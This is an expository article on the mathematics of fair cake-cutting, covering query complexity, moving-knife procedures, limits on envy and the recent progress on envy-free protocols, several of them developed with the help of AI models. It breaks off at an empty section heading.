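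To test whether a mark is early, the referee needs one cut query, to Ann, and evaluation queries to all the others. He searches inwards from both ends in doubling steps and then narrows the range by bisection, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the distance to the nearer end. Lopsided splits therefore take few tests to find, and balanced splits quickly reduce the size of the groups. If every split were even and took log₂ k tests for a group of k agents, the whole division would take fewer than 2n tests. Halving, by contrast, uses about n cut queries in every round.

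An agent is hard to place if her own stretch, from her j-th to her (j + 1)-th mark, lies strictly inside Ann's, because she values both the left part and the right part too little to join either group. But for every such agent there is another whose stretch contains Ann's and who would accept either side, so the cake has more than one proportional division. This lets the algorithm always cut at the left end of Ann's stretch. It puts Ann and the agents inside her stretch in the right-hand group, and builds the left-hand group around a second agent, whom it tests alongside Ann. A group of k agents may then start with slightly less than the usual guarantee, but once one suitable agent has taken a piece worth 1/n from the left end, the other k − 1 all value the rest at (k − 1)/n or more.

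None of this contradicts the lower bounds, which count cut and evaluation queries together. The Late-Early algorithm needs fewer marks because it asks many more evaluation queries.

| Method | Cut queries | Evaluation queries |
|---|---|---|
| Moving knife by questions, fixed threshold | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | none |
| Even–Paz | at most n log₂ n | none |
| Even–Paz, randomized | O(n) on average | O(n log n) on average |
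| Late-Early | O(n) | O(n²) |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how hard each kind of question is to answer. Robertson and Webb wanted few cuts so that nobody would receive a pile of crumbs, but marking a good does not break it up. Edmonds and Pruhs see no reason why heirs would find evaluation queries easier than cut queries, and if the two are equally hard, Even–Paz is still the better method. However, fewer evaluation queries may be enough. Arndt and colleagues report that in August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a method found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol. For any fixed ε > 0, it keeps the number of cut queries proportional to n and needs only on the order of n^(1+ε) evaluation queries.

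### Knives that questions cannot replace

According to Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Dubins and Spanier's procedure is the only moving-knife procedure that finitely many questions can reproduce exactly. Each of its stopping points depends on a single agent's valuation, so one cut query finds it. Other procedures stop where two valuations jointly meet a condition.

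A. K. Austin's 1982 procedure, the simplest example, finds a piece that two agents both value at exactly 1/2. Ann holds one knife at the left end of the cake and another where the part between them is worth 1/2 to her. She moves both knives to the right, keeping the part between them worth 1/2 to her, until the right-hand knife reaches the end of the cake. The left-hand knife is then where the right-hand one began, so if Bob values the part between the knives at b at the start, he values it at 1 − b at the end. One of these numbers is at least 1/2 and the other at most 1/2, so by the intermediate-value theorem he values the part between the knives at exactly 1/2 at some moment, and he calls out then.

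If Ann values the whole cake evenly and Bob wants only the chocolate in the left half, the knives stop at 1/4 and 3/4. One agent takes the middle and the other takes the two ends. Both consider the shares exactly equal, whereas a proportional division guarantees only that each agent gets at least half by their own valuation.

No finite number of questions can guarantee this result. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026) proves this even when one of the two valuations is length, which everyone knows. After any number of questions, the referee knows the lengths and values of only finitely many intervals. If he next names a position, an imaginary opponent can still choose how much value lies to its left, and if he names a value, the opponent can choose the position. Only finitely many of these choices would create a set of intervals with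 both length 1/2 and value 1/2, so the opponent can always avoid them.

Approximate halving is easier. Brânzei and Nisan show that a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε) is enough to find two cuts that bring both agents within ε of exact halves, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of queries.

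Kawase and colleagues also add moving knives back as another kind of query. In their problem, each of n agents must receive a share of total length exactly 1/n that she values at 1/n or more, as when land plots have a standard area. One of their two-knife queries slides a window of fixed length along the cake until enough agents value its contents at their thresholds. If n is a power of two, a window half as long as the cake can split the agents into two equal groups, much as Even and Paz do. Repeating this takes n − 1 two-knife queries and at most 2n − 2 real cuts, and some cakes need 2n − 2 cuts under any method. In the other query, which follows Austin, one agent moves two knives while keeping the value between them fixed, and stops when the part between them reaches a given length. This query lets Kawase and colleagues divide the cake exactly for any n with O(n log n) real cuts.

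## Who can envy whom, and by how much

The procedure guarantees every agent a proportional share, whether the referee moves a knife or asks questions. Some agents may still envy others, but an agent can envy only those who leave after she does.

### The direction of envy

Suppose agent i is still present when somebody else takes a piece P. As in the proof of proportionality, P is worth at most her threshold to her. With fixed thresholds, that is 1/n, and she ends up with a share Xᵢ worth at least 1/n. Therefore

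Vᵢ(P) ≤ 1/n ≤ Vᵢ(Xᵢ).

With updated thresholds, let R be the cake that remained just before that cut, and k the number of agents then present. Her threshold was Vᵢ(R)/k. An updated threshold never falls while an agent waits, so her own share is worth at least as much. Therefore

Vᵢ(P) ≤ Vᵢ(R)/k ≤ Vᵢ(Xᵢ).

Lindner and Rothe use the same argument for a related method in *Degrees of Guaranteed Envy-Freeness in Finite Bounded Cake-Cutting Protocols* (2009). Like the guarantee of a fair share, this result holds no matter how the other agents behave.

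Envy therefore cannot form a cycle when everyone uses the recommended strategy. If Ann envied Bob, Bob envied Carol and Carol envied Ann, then Bob would have left after Ann, Carol after Bob, and Ann after Carol, which is impossible.

A cycle is the easiest kind of envy to remove, because each person can take the piece she envies and everyone gains. A moving-knife division leaves no such cycles, so any envy that remains is harder to remove. In any swap of whole pieces, the participant who left last receives a piece cut before her own, which she values no more than her own. Unless she values the two equally, removing the envy requires new cuts.

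In the six-segment example with fixed thresholds, A leaves first, C second and B last. C values her own piece at 4 points and B's at 6, so she envies B. A values each of the three pieces at 4 points and envies nobody. With updated thresholds, C waits longer and takes a piece she values at 5 points, the same as the piece she leaves for B. She no longer envies anyone, but A values C's larger piece at 4⅔ points and her own at 4, so A now envies C.

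The rule does not hold for the version in which agents mark the whole cake in advance. Suppose A values the six segments equally, as before, while Dan gives them 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 and 3 points and Eve gives them 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4. A takes the first two segments. Dan's second mark is at 4.8 and Eve's is at 5, so Dan takes the stretch from 2 to 4.8. Eve values that stretch at 7.2 points and the remainder, which she gets, at 4.8 points. She therefore envies Dan, who left before her. Under either threshold rule, she would have called before the knife reached 4.8.

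### The size of envy

The first agent to leave values her own share at exactly 1/n and everything else at (n − 1)/n. In the worst case, one other agent receives all of that remaining value.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol divide a cake. Ann values the leftmost 3/10 at 1/3 and the rightmost third at 2/3, spread evenly within each part, and assigns no value to the middle. Bob and Carol value the whole cake evenly. Ann calls first, at 3/10, and leaves with her piece. If Bob takes the next piece, it ends at 19/30 with fixed thresholds and at 13/20 with updated ones. In both cases Carol's piece contains the whole rightmost third, so Ann values it at 2/3, twice as much as her own.

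The construction works for any n. Ann assigns a value of 1/n to a stretch at the left end that is slightly shorter than 1/n of the cake, and (n − 1)/n to the rightmost nth. Everyone else values the cake evenly. Ann leaves first, and the last agent's piece is longer than 1/n, so it contains the entire rightmost nth. With ten agents, Ann values her own piece at one tenth and the last agent's at nine tenths. If a theorem requires positive densities everywhere, Ann can assign a tiny value to the middle, and the last piece is then worth almost nine tenths to her.

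With fixed thresholds, agents who leave later can envy as strongly as those who leave earlier. If the second-to-last agent places no value on the earlier pieces, she takes 1/n and leaves (n − 1)/n for the last agent. Updated thresholds prevent this because an agent who calls when k agents are present takes what she values at 1/k of the remainder, so she cannot value any later piece at more than k − 1 times her own. When only two agents are left, the one who calls takes half of the remainder by her own valuation and cannot envy the other.

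### The number of envy relations

Among n agents there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which the first might envy the second. Lindner and Rothe observe that in a proportional division nobody can envy everyone else, because the shares would then add up to more than the whole cake. Proportionality alone therefore allows up to n(n − 2) envy relations. The one-way rule roughly halves this number.

With updated thresholds, consider an agent who leaves when k agents are present. She envies nobody who left before her. The k − 1 later pieces are together worth k − 1 times her own, so they are worth as much as hers on average, and at least one of them is no better than hers. She can envy at most k − 2 people. Adding this up from the first agent to the last but one gives

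(n − 2) + (n − 3) + … + 1 + 0 = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2,

which is the count that Brams and colleagues give.

The procedure can produce this much envy. Suppose the cake has n segments and agent i places no value on the segments before the i-th. When k agents, including her, remain to be served, she values the i-th segment at 1/k and the last segment at nothing, and spreads the rest of her value equally over the segments in between. The second-to-last agent instead values the final two segments equally, and the last agent values only the final segment. Each agent then takes her own segment and envies everyone after her except the last agent.

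With fixed thresholds, the first agent is in the same position as before and can envy at most n − 2 others. The second agent need not be. She takes 1/n of the whole cake, but if she placed no value on the first piece, the n − 2 later pieces are together worth (n − 1)/n to her, which is enough for each of them to be worth more than hers. The same is true of every agent after her except the last, so all of them may envy everyone who leaves later. The maximum is

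(n − 2) + [(n − 2) + (n − 3) + … + 1] = (n − 2)(n + 1)/2,

and the segments above attain it if agents 2 to n − 1 each value their own segment at 1/n and the later ones equally. This is n − 2 more than with updated thresholds, one extra for each agent between the first and the last.

For three agents, the formula gives two envy relations. Both occur in the six-segment example when the knife moves from right to left. B leaves first with a piece it values at 4 points and envies C, whose piece it values at 4⅓. C leaves next with a piece it values at 4 points and envies A, whose piece it values at 5.

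It is easy to pair one version's rule with the other version's count. In a 2007 draft, Brams and colleagues have each agent call at 1/n of the cake but give the smaller total, which is correct only for updated thresholds. Their 2010 paper changes the rule to match that total. Walsh (2011), in *Online cake cutting*, writes that only the first n − 2 agents to receive cake can be envious. This also holds for updated thresholds, but with fixed thresholds the second-to-last agent can be envious too, as C is in the six-segment example.

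Lindner and Rothe's figures support the larger count. They analyse a version of the last-diminisher procedure with a fixed threshold of 1/n, in which the last two agents use cut-and-choose. Their result amounts to a maximum of n(n − 1)/2 − 2 envy relations, one fewer than with the fixed-threshold knife, because cut-and-choose prevents the second-to-last agent from envying the last.

Another proposed method serves two agents in each round, one from each end of the cake, and uses an envy-free method for the last three. With seven agents, this lowers the maximum number of instances of envy from 19 to 16. The moving knife with updated thresholds allows only 15, and the gap widens as agents are added. Two agents who leave together may both envy everyone who stays, whereas an agent who leaves alone with an updated threshold cannot envy all of them.

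### Comparison with halving

Brams and colleagues compare the moving-knife procedure with divide-and-conquer, their version of Even and Paz's halving method. They count only envy that no exchange of pieces could remove, because divide-and-conquer, unlike the moving knife, can leave two people envying each other. With four agents, for example, A may be assigned to the left side and C to the right, and each may end up preferring the other's piece, in which case they swap.

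By this count, halving allows the same maximum total as the knife with updated thresholds, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. Brams and colleagues prove that the total is the same however many agents each cut sends to the left, provided that both groups regard their part as large enough. However, the first agent to leave with the knife may envy n − 2 others, while halving limits every agent to envying at most n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 1, where ⌊log₂ n⌋ is log₂ n rounded down. No other way of splitting the groups gives a lower maximum for any one agent.

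Suppose eight agents split into two groups of four in the first round, and Ann goes left. She values the right piece at no more than half the cake, and four people share it, so at least one of them gets no more than 1/8 by her valuation. Ann ends up with at least 1/8, so she does not envy that person. In the second round, her group splits into pairs, and by the same reasoning she does not envy at least one member of the other pair. In the third round, she and her partner divide a piece, and she does not envy him. That makes three of the other seven people, so she can envy at most four. In the moving-knife procedure, the first cut separates one agent from the other seven, so if Ann takes that first piece, this reasoning guarantees only one person she does not envy.

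Halving also limits the size of the envy when n is a power of two. Some cut separates Ann from anyone she envies, and she valued that agent's side at no more than half of what her group was sharing. She therefore never values an envied piece at more than half the cake. Under the moving-knife procedure with eight agents, an envied piece can be worth 7/8 of the cake to her.

These advantages depend partly on the agents actually making the trades. Lindner and Rothe count all envy, including envy that trades would remove, and by that measure halving can be worse than the moving-knife procedure.

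| Maximum number of | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy relations, knife with fixed thresholds | 5 | 27 | 119 |
| Envy relations, knife with updated thresholds | 3 | 21 | 105 |
| Envy relations, halving before trades | 4 | 32 | 176 |
| Envy relations, halving after trades | 3 | 21 | 105 |
| People one agent envies, knife | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| People one agent envies, halving | 1 | 4 | 11 |

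Before trades, all eight agents may each envy four others at once, for a total of 32 envy relations. Lindner and Rothe call their measure utilitarian because it adds up everyone's envy, and they call Brams and colleagues' measure egalitarian because it is based on the most envious person. Which matters more presumably depends on whether one very aggrieved heir causes more trouble than several mildly aggrieved ones.

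All of these numbers are worst cases. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* reports a laboratory experiment in which 133 people divided cakes with computer players that always followed the recommended strategy. The human player envied somebody in 64% of divisions with the three-agent moving-knife procedure (fixed thresholds, with marks instead of a real knife), 77% with the four-agent version and 93% with four-agent halving.

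The figure for halving doesn't contradict Brams and colleagues' bound, which limits how many people an agent envies rather than how often she envies someone. The experiment's version of halving also had no trading step. The experimenters gave each procedure its own cake, with valuations that rewarded strategic play, and the subjects often ignored the recommended cuts. The last diminisher, which in theory is equivalent to the moving knife, produced envy in only 49% of divisions with three agents and 55% with four. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which procedure causes less envy, but they suggest that envy also arises outside contrived examples.

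### Is it bad to leave early?

An agent who leaves later does not envy one who left earlier, so if the two have the same valuation, the later agent's piece is worth at least as much to both of them.

An agent who leaves later may get much more than one who leaves earlier, even by the earlier agent's own valuation. *Don't cry to be the first! Symmetric fair division algorithms exist* (Chèze, 2018) gives an example for the last diminisher that applies equally to the fixed-threshold knife. Two of three agents value the cake evenly, so both call at 1/3, and one of them takes the piece and leaves. The third agent takes the next piece, from 1/3 to 1/2. The agent who lost the tie gets the rest, which she and the winner of the tie both value at 1/2, while the winner has only 1/3.

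Chèze considers this unfair, citing Aristotle's principle that equal people should get equal shares. Tossing a coin to break the tie gives both the same chance of the larger share, but one of them still gets the smaller one. Chèze therefore constructs a proportional method without coin tosses, in which an agent's position on the list never affects the value she receives. It needs on the order of n³ queries, which is more than the moving-knife procedure needs but far fewer than the known methods that remove all envy. Under Chèze's method, agents with different tastes may still envy one another.

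With the moving knife, the order of the list matters only when there is a tie. Otherwise the agents' tastes decide who leaves when, and shuffling the names changes nothing. (If agents who know one another's valuations choose their thresholds strategically, Brânzei and Miltersen prove, the resulting equilibria are envy-free for positive densities.)

An early leaver envies only pieces that were cut after she left. Walsh studies cake-cutting at office parties, where people come and go, and calls a procedure immediately envy-free if no agent prefers a piece that somebody else received while she was present. The moving knife has this property when everyone is there from the start. Later pieces matter more to heirs dividing a field, who will see one another's plots for years, than to a colleague who takes her slice back to her desk and may never learn what the others got.

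Choosing the knife's direction at random seems a natural remedy, since the person who likes the left end best would then not always leave first, and it sometimes works. If the knife starts from the right in the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, Ann still calls first, at 5/6, but she now takes half of the part she likes best. Bob and Carol then use updated thresholds to split the rest equally, and nobody envies anyone.

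In the six-segment example with fixed thresholds, the coin toss helps less, because C envies whoever gets the surplus, which is B if the knife starts from the left and A if it starts from the right.

Choosing the starting end by coin toss can also leave the amount of envy unchanged. Brams and colleagues give an example with three valuations that are symmetric about the middle of the cake. A's density falls from 2 at either end to 0 in the middle, B's falls from 3/2 to 1/2, and C's is constant. They use it to show that halving can leave envy whichever end it starts from, and the same is true of the moving knife. With updated thresholds and a knife moving from the left, A takes the first 0.21 of the cake, C takes the stretch from there to 0.61, and B gets the rest. A values her own share at 1/3 and B's at about 0.48. If the knife starts from the right, the division is the mirror image, and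 A envies B by the same amount.

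## What it takes to remove envy

In the basic procedure, an agent who calls out takes her piece and leaves before the others divide the rest of the cake, so she cannot tell whether one of them will get a piece she would have preferred. To avoid envy, she would have to see all the pieces before committing to one. In 1980, Walter Stromquist found a way to arrange this for three agents.

### The sword and the three knives

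A referee moves a sword slowly across the cake from left to right. Each of the three agents holds a knife over the part to the right of the sword, keeping it where it would cut that part into two pieces she values equally. At every moment, the sword and the middle knife mark out a left, a middle and a right piece.

An agent calls out as soon as the left piece is worth as much to her as the better of the other two. The referee then cuts at the sword and at the middle knife, and the caller takes the left piece. Of the other two agents, the one whose knife is nearer the sword takes the middle piece, and the other takes the right piece. If several agents call at once, the referee picks one as the caller.

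Somebody must call eventually, because the left piece grows from nothing to the whole cake. The caller envies nobody, since no other piece is worth more to her than the left one. The other two did not call earlier, so each thinks the middle or right piece is at least as good as the left.

The two agents who did not call also each get whichever of the middle and right pieces they prefer. An agent whose knife is to the left of the second cut values the middle piece at half or more of what lies beyond the sword, so she is content with it. An agent whose knife is to the right of the cut is likewise content with the right piece, and the owner of the middle knife values the two pieces equally. If the caller owns the middle knife, the other two knives lie on opposite sides of the cut, so each agent gets the piece she prefers. If the caller owns an outer knife, the owner of the middle knife will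 accept either piece, and the rule gives the other outer agent the one she prefers.

The argument requires the knives to move continuously. If an agent places no value on some stretch of cake, her halfway point may jump from one end of it to the other, and the left piece could then go from too small to too large without being the right size in between. The sword has to stop while she slides her knife across the stretch. She loses nothing by doing this, because every position along the way still gives her two equal halves.

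In the six-segment example, A calls when the sword is at about 2.18. C's knife is the middle one, at 4.36, so C takes the middle piece and B takes the right one.

| | Left piece | Middle piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | **4.36** | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| Value to B | 2.18 | 3.27 | **6.55** |
| Value to C | 2.18 | **4.91** | 4.91 |

In the basic procedure with updated thresholds, A called at 2 and then envied C. Here she can see at 2 that the middle piece would be better than hers, so she waits until she values the two equally.

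### From three agents to five

Several later procedures for three agents need fewer knives. In the Levmore–Cook procedure of 1981, one agent cuts the cake into thirds she values equally. If the other two want the same third, two knives at right angles divide that third. The cake must therefore be two-dimensional, and the shares may be disconnected. The Robertson–Webb procedure also needs a two-dimensional cake. The agent whose mark for a third of the cake is leftmost takes that piece, then rotates a single knife over the rest, keeping the two sides equal in value to her, until another agent also finds them equal. The Barbanel–Brams procedure of 2004 uses two knives on an interval. One agent moves them, keeping two of the three pieces equal in value to her, until another agent sees a tie.

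If shares may consist of several intervals, Austin's two-knife procedure gives a solution that is easier to check. In the version in *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions*, a knife moves until one agent, say Alice, calls that the piece is worth a third of the cake to her. Alice and Bob then use Austin's procedure to split the rest into two parts that both consider equal. Carol chooses first from the three pieces, Bob second, and Alice takes the last. Carol envies no one because she chooses first, and Alice envies no one because she values all three pieces at exactly 1/3. Bob considers the two new parts equal and at least as good as the first piece, and Carol can take only one of them, so he envies no one either.

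Brams, Taylor and Zwicker (1997) dealt with four agents in *A moving-knife solution to the four-person envy-free cake-division problem*. Alice and Bob apply Austin's procedure to the cake and then to each half, which gives four pieces that both value at a quarter of the cake. Carol trims her favourite piece, if necessary, until she values it the same as her second favourite, and puts the trimmings aside. Donna, Carol, Bob and Alice then choose pieces in that order, and Carol must take the trimmed piece if Donna has not. Nobody envies anybody so far, because Donna chose first, Carol got one of her two equal favourites, and Alice and Bob each got an untrimmed quarter.

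The trimmings must still be divided. Suppose Carol took the trimmed piece. Alice and Bob would not envy her even if she also got all the trimmings, because they would value her total share at only a quarter. Bob and Donna therefore divide the trimmings into four parts that both consider equal, and the agents choose in the order Carol, Alice, Donna, Bob. Alice does not envy Carol, for the reason just given, or Donna and Bob, because she chooses before them. If Donna took the trimmed piece, she and Carol exchange roles. This simple version may take 13 cuts, six for each four-way split and one for the trim, while the published procedure needs only 11.

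Saberi and Wang found a moving-knife procedure for five agents with disconnected shares, as Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) note in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues showed in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (November 2026) that continuous movement can also give five agents connected pieces. They obtained the algorithm from the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra and then spent several weeks simplifying it.

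Their method generalizes a feature of Stromquist's procedure: whichever of the three agents takes the left piece, the other two can share the middle and right pieces without envying each other. With five agents, whoever leaves, the remaining four must be able to share four pieces without envying one another. An "anchor" knife moves from left to right, with two of the four pieces on each side of it, one next to the anchor and one at the end of the cake. Four other knives keep these pieces as large as possible while always meeting this requirement. The pieces then completely fill at least one side of the anchor, and any gap lies between the two pieces on the other side.

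The gap on the right starts as the whole cake, which everybody wants, and eventually disappears. At some moment in between, one agent values this gap exactly as much as her favourite among the other pieces, and nobody else strictly prefers it. She takes the gap, and the other four agents share the remaining four pieces. Nothing is left over, because when there is a gap on the right there is none on the left. The proof assumes that every stretch of cake has some value to everyone.

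### Why finitely many questions are not enough

Stromquist and Douglas Woodall each proved in 1980 that an envy-free division into connected pieces exists for any number of agents with additive, continuous valuations. However, Stromquist proved in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (2008) that no finite protocol is guaranteed to find such a division for three or more agents. In his model, each step is a cut query from the left end of the cake, after which every agent reveals how much they value the part up to the new mark. The number of steps need not be bounded in advance, but the protocol must always stop.

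The proof uses valuations that leave no room for error. Suppose that two particular cuts, at x and y, give pieces with these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Value to B | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Value to C | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

If A takes the left piece, B the middle and C the right, nobody envies anybody. Stromquist also requires every density to stay between about 0.71 and 1.41, which limits how much the agents can disagree about any sliver of cake. Under this restriction, no other pair of cuts avoids envy, because A and B both insist on the middle piece if the cuts move apart, and nobody accepts that piece if they move closer together.

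If both cuts move to the right, A and C prefer the left piece to the right one, so B has to take the right piece. B accepts it only if the sliver that the middle piece lost on its left is worth at least twice as much to B as the sliver it gained on its right. Because of the limits on the densities, A and C must then value the lost sliver at more than half of the gained one, so both prefer the left piece to the middle one and nobody takes the middle. The same reasoning applies if both cuts move to the left.

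A successful protocol must therefore mark exactly x and y. An imaginary opponent can prevent this. Whenever an agent's answer is about to fall on x or y, the opponent slightly changes the other two agents' valuations near those points, which moves the correct cuts but leaves this answer and all earlier ones unchanged. By confining the changes to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, the opponent ends up with definite valuations for which the protocol never marks the correct cuts. Stromquist compares the protocol to someone guessing an arbitrary real number who hears only "too high" or "too low". Random choices do not help, because a random protocol that always succeeded would have to succeed for every outcome of its coin tosses.

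The sword stops where the caller values the left piece as much as another piece, whose boundary may depend on someone else's knife. No single agent can identify that point alone, as she could with the basic knife, but the sword reaches it because it passes through every point.

### Settling for a little envy

A finite method can still find connected pieces if the agents tolerate a small amount of envy. A division is ε-envy-free if no agent values another's piece more than ε above her own, where the whole cake is worth 1. The basic moving knife does poorly by this measure, since the first agent to leave may envy someone by as much as (n − 2)/n.

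*Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm that limits envy to 1/3 for any number of agents. A moving knife can achieve this if agents call when the piece is worth 1/3 of the cake to them, instead of 1/n. When only one agent is left, or when none of the remaining agents values the rest at 1/3, one of them takes all of it. An agent who called has a piece worth 1/3 to her, so no other piece can be worth more than 2/3 to her, and her envy is at most 1/3. An agent who never called values each piece that somebody called for at 1/3 or less, and she values the remainder at less than 1/3 unless she gets it herself, so her envy is also at most 1/3.

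For three agents, this rule is the basic procedure with fixed thresholds. But if ten agents all value the cake evenly, three of them get a third each and seven get nothing. Those seven have envy of 1/3, more than three times the proportional share of 1/10, which the rule no longer guarantees. Barman and Kulkarni (2022), in *Approximation Algorithms for Envy-Free Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, point out that envy measured as a ratio is unbounded for agents with no cake.

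Arunachaleswaran, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, limit the ratio instead. In their version of the moving knife, an agent who takes a piece stays in the procedure. The knife sweeps an unassigned stretch until some agent values the swept part at a small amount δ more than what she holds. She takes the new piece and puts her old one back. Each exchange raises one agent's value by δ, so at most n/δ exchanges can occur. When they end, nobody values another's piece, or any unassigned gap, at more than δ above her own piece.

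At that point the cake consists of at most n pieces and n + 1 gaps, so each agent values her own piece at roughly 1/(2n) or more, which is half a fair share. Attaching the gaps to neighbouring pieces completes the division, and no agent then values another's piece at more than about twice her own. The basic knife guarantees everyone 1/n, but an agent may value another's piece at up to n − 1 times her own. The better choice depends on whether agents mind more about falling short of a fair share or about a neighbour doing much better. For three agents the basic knife's worst ratio is also 2, so there is little reason to give up its proportional guarantee.

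The exchanges also guarantee at least about a third of the maximum Nash welfare for connected divisions. The n − 1 cuts of the best such division break the current pieces and gaps into at most 3n fragments, an average of at most three per agent. If an agent's share in the best division consists of c fragments, it is worth at most about c times what she has now, because no fragment is worth noticeably more to her than her own piece. The best division's Nash welfare therefore exceeds the current level by at most about a factor of the geometric mean of these numbers c, which is no larger than their average and so at most 3.

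Aumann and Dombb showed that requiring connected pieces to be envy-free can reduce the best possible total welfare, the sum of the n agents' values, by a factor on the order of √n.

Barman and Kulkarni later reduced the additive envy from 1/3 to slightly over 1/4 and also bounded envy as a ratio. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues still cited this bound in November 2026 for algorithms that must run quickly with any number of agents, n. The obstacle is computing time. Brânzei and Nisan showed that a number of questions proportional to n/ε is enough to find a division with envy at most ε, but working out the division from the answers may take far too long when n is large.

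For a fixed number of agents, it was not known how fast the number of questions must grow as ε shrinks. Mackenzie and Suzuki answered this in November 2026 for every number of agents except six.

| Agents | Questions that are enough | Questions that some cakes require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | order of log(1/ε) | order of log(1/ε) |
| 5 | order of log²(1/ε) | order of log(1/ε) |
| 6 | order of 1/ε | order of log(1/ε) |
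| 7 or more | order of 1/ε | order of ε^(−1/3) |

With seven agents, each thousandfold reduction in the permitted envy multiplies the lower bound on the number of questions by ten. With three or four agents, each such reduction adds only a fixed number of questions. To prove the bound for seven, Mackenzie and Suzuki encode a long hidden path in the agents' comparisons of pieces. Any division with small enough envy reveals where the path ends, but each answer reveals only a short stretch of it. The AI systems Codex and Claude developed the proofs under the two researchers' direction.

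### Giving up connected pieces

If shares may consist of many intervals, finitely many questions can remove envy completely. John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a method for three agents in the early 1960s that needs at most five cuts. In 1995 Brams and Taylor published a method for any number of agents. It always stops, but no limit on the number of steps holds for all valuations. In *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in 1990 three researchers in the field, including Gasarch, thought no method existed with a limit that depends only on the number of agents.

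The general methods build on the idea in the four-agent procedure that Alice and Bob would not mind if Carol received all the trimmings. Suppose that the agents have divided part of the cake without envy and that R is what remains. Agent i dominates agent j if

Vᵢ(Xᵢ) − Vᵢ(Xⱼ) ≥ Vᵢ(R),

so that i would not envy j even if j got everything in R. Once all the agents outside some group dominate all the agents inside it, the outsiders can leave with what they have. The group then divides R among its own members, and the same method applies to fewer people.

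However, i's advantage over j may be tiny. In each round, one agent cuts the remainder into n pieces of equal value to her, and trimming produces an envy-free division of part of it. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) describes a version in which the cutter values what is left after each round at no more than (n − 2)/n of the previous remainder. If her advantage is a billionth of the remainder, she needs many rounds before it covers what is left, and her advantage could be even smaller.

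Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first method with a fixed limit in 2016. It produces so many partial divisions that agents can exchange pieces among them to create large enough advantages. For n agents, the limit is a tower of six n's, n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))). Even for n = 2, it has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. In 2023 Sokolov modified the method and reduced the limit to n^(8n²(1 + o(1))), where o(1) approaches zero as n grows.

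Progress became much faster in the autumn of 2026. In September, Ye and Bai reduced the number of queries to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. When Alice has only a tiny advantage over someone's piece, they add a little cake to that piece so that she would accept it in exchange for her own. When her advantage is large, a moderate number of rounds makes the remainder smaller than that advantage. The procedure then needs only polynomially many partial divisions. The factor 2ⁿ comes from the trimming step in each round.

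In *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, Psomas (2026) argues that the field needed an understandable method more than a faster one. Two other researchers had used a five-agent counterexample to expose an error in an early version of Aziz and Mackenzie's proof, and Psomas admits that he doesn't understand the corrected version. His method needs 2^(O(n log n)) queries, more than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof take only a few pages. The extra queries seem a reasonable trade for a shorter proof, since few people had checked the earlier result closely.

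The same month, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave the first polynomial query bound that holds for all valuations. The method samples random points of the cake and uses small slices to compensate agents who would otherwise be envious. The division is always exactly envy-free, but the number of queries is random, with an average of about n³⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mackenzie and Suzuki lowered this average to about n⁵ in November. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) obtained an average of order n¹² log n for both cake and chores.

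In *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Aziz (2026) then removed the need for randomness. His method speeds up the trimming step, in which earlier methods searched through the possible orders of agents and pieces one by one. There are n! ways to match agents with pieces, but a single table of answers can serve all of them. Each match gives estimates of what the agents' trimmed pieces are worth to them, and the method tests the median estimates. A failed test rules out at least half of the remaining matches. With ten agents, there are more than 3.6 million possible matches, but about 22 rounds of halving are enough. The whole division takes on the order of n⁶ log n queries.

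On 2 December 2026, *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* showed that the number of queries needed without randomness grows in proportion to n³. Its method permanently settles each of the n² comparisons between an agent and a bundle, using an average number of queries proportional to n. The matching lower bound holds even if all the valuations are smooth and almost uniform. The paper lists eleven researchers, including Aziz, Mackenzie, Suzuki, Psomas and Ye, as contributors rather than authors because the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra produced most of the text.

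| Date | Source | Queries for n agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | tower of six n's |
| 2023 | Sokolov | n^(8n²(1 + o(1))) |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | polynomial × 2ⁿ |
| October 2026 | Psomas | 2^(O(n log n)) |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | about n³⁰ on average, later n⁵ |
| November 2026 | Farhadi and Hajiaghayi | n¹² log n on average |
| November 2026 | Aziz | n⁶ log n |
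| December 2026 | *Tight Deterministic Bounds* | n³ |

Removing envy takes far more queries than guaranteeing proportional shares. Ignoring constant factors, n³ is about a billion for 1,024 agents, compared with 10,240 queries for the halving method. The agents may also have to accept shares of many scattered intervals. Randomized methods might do better than n³ on average, since the best lower bound for them, by Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, is only on the order of n².

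## What agents gain by waiting

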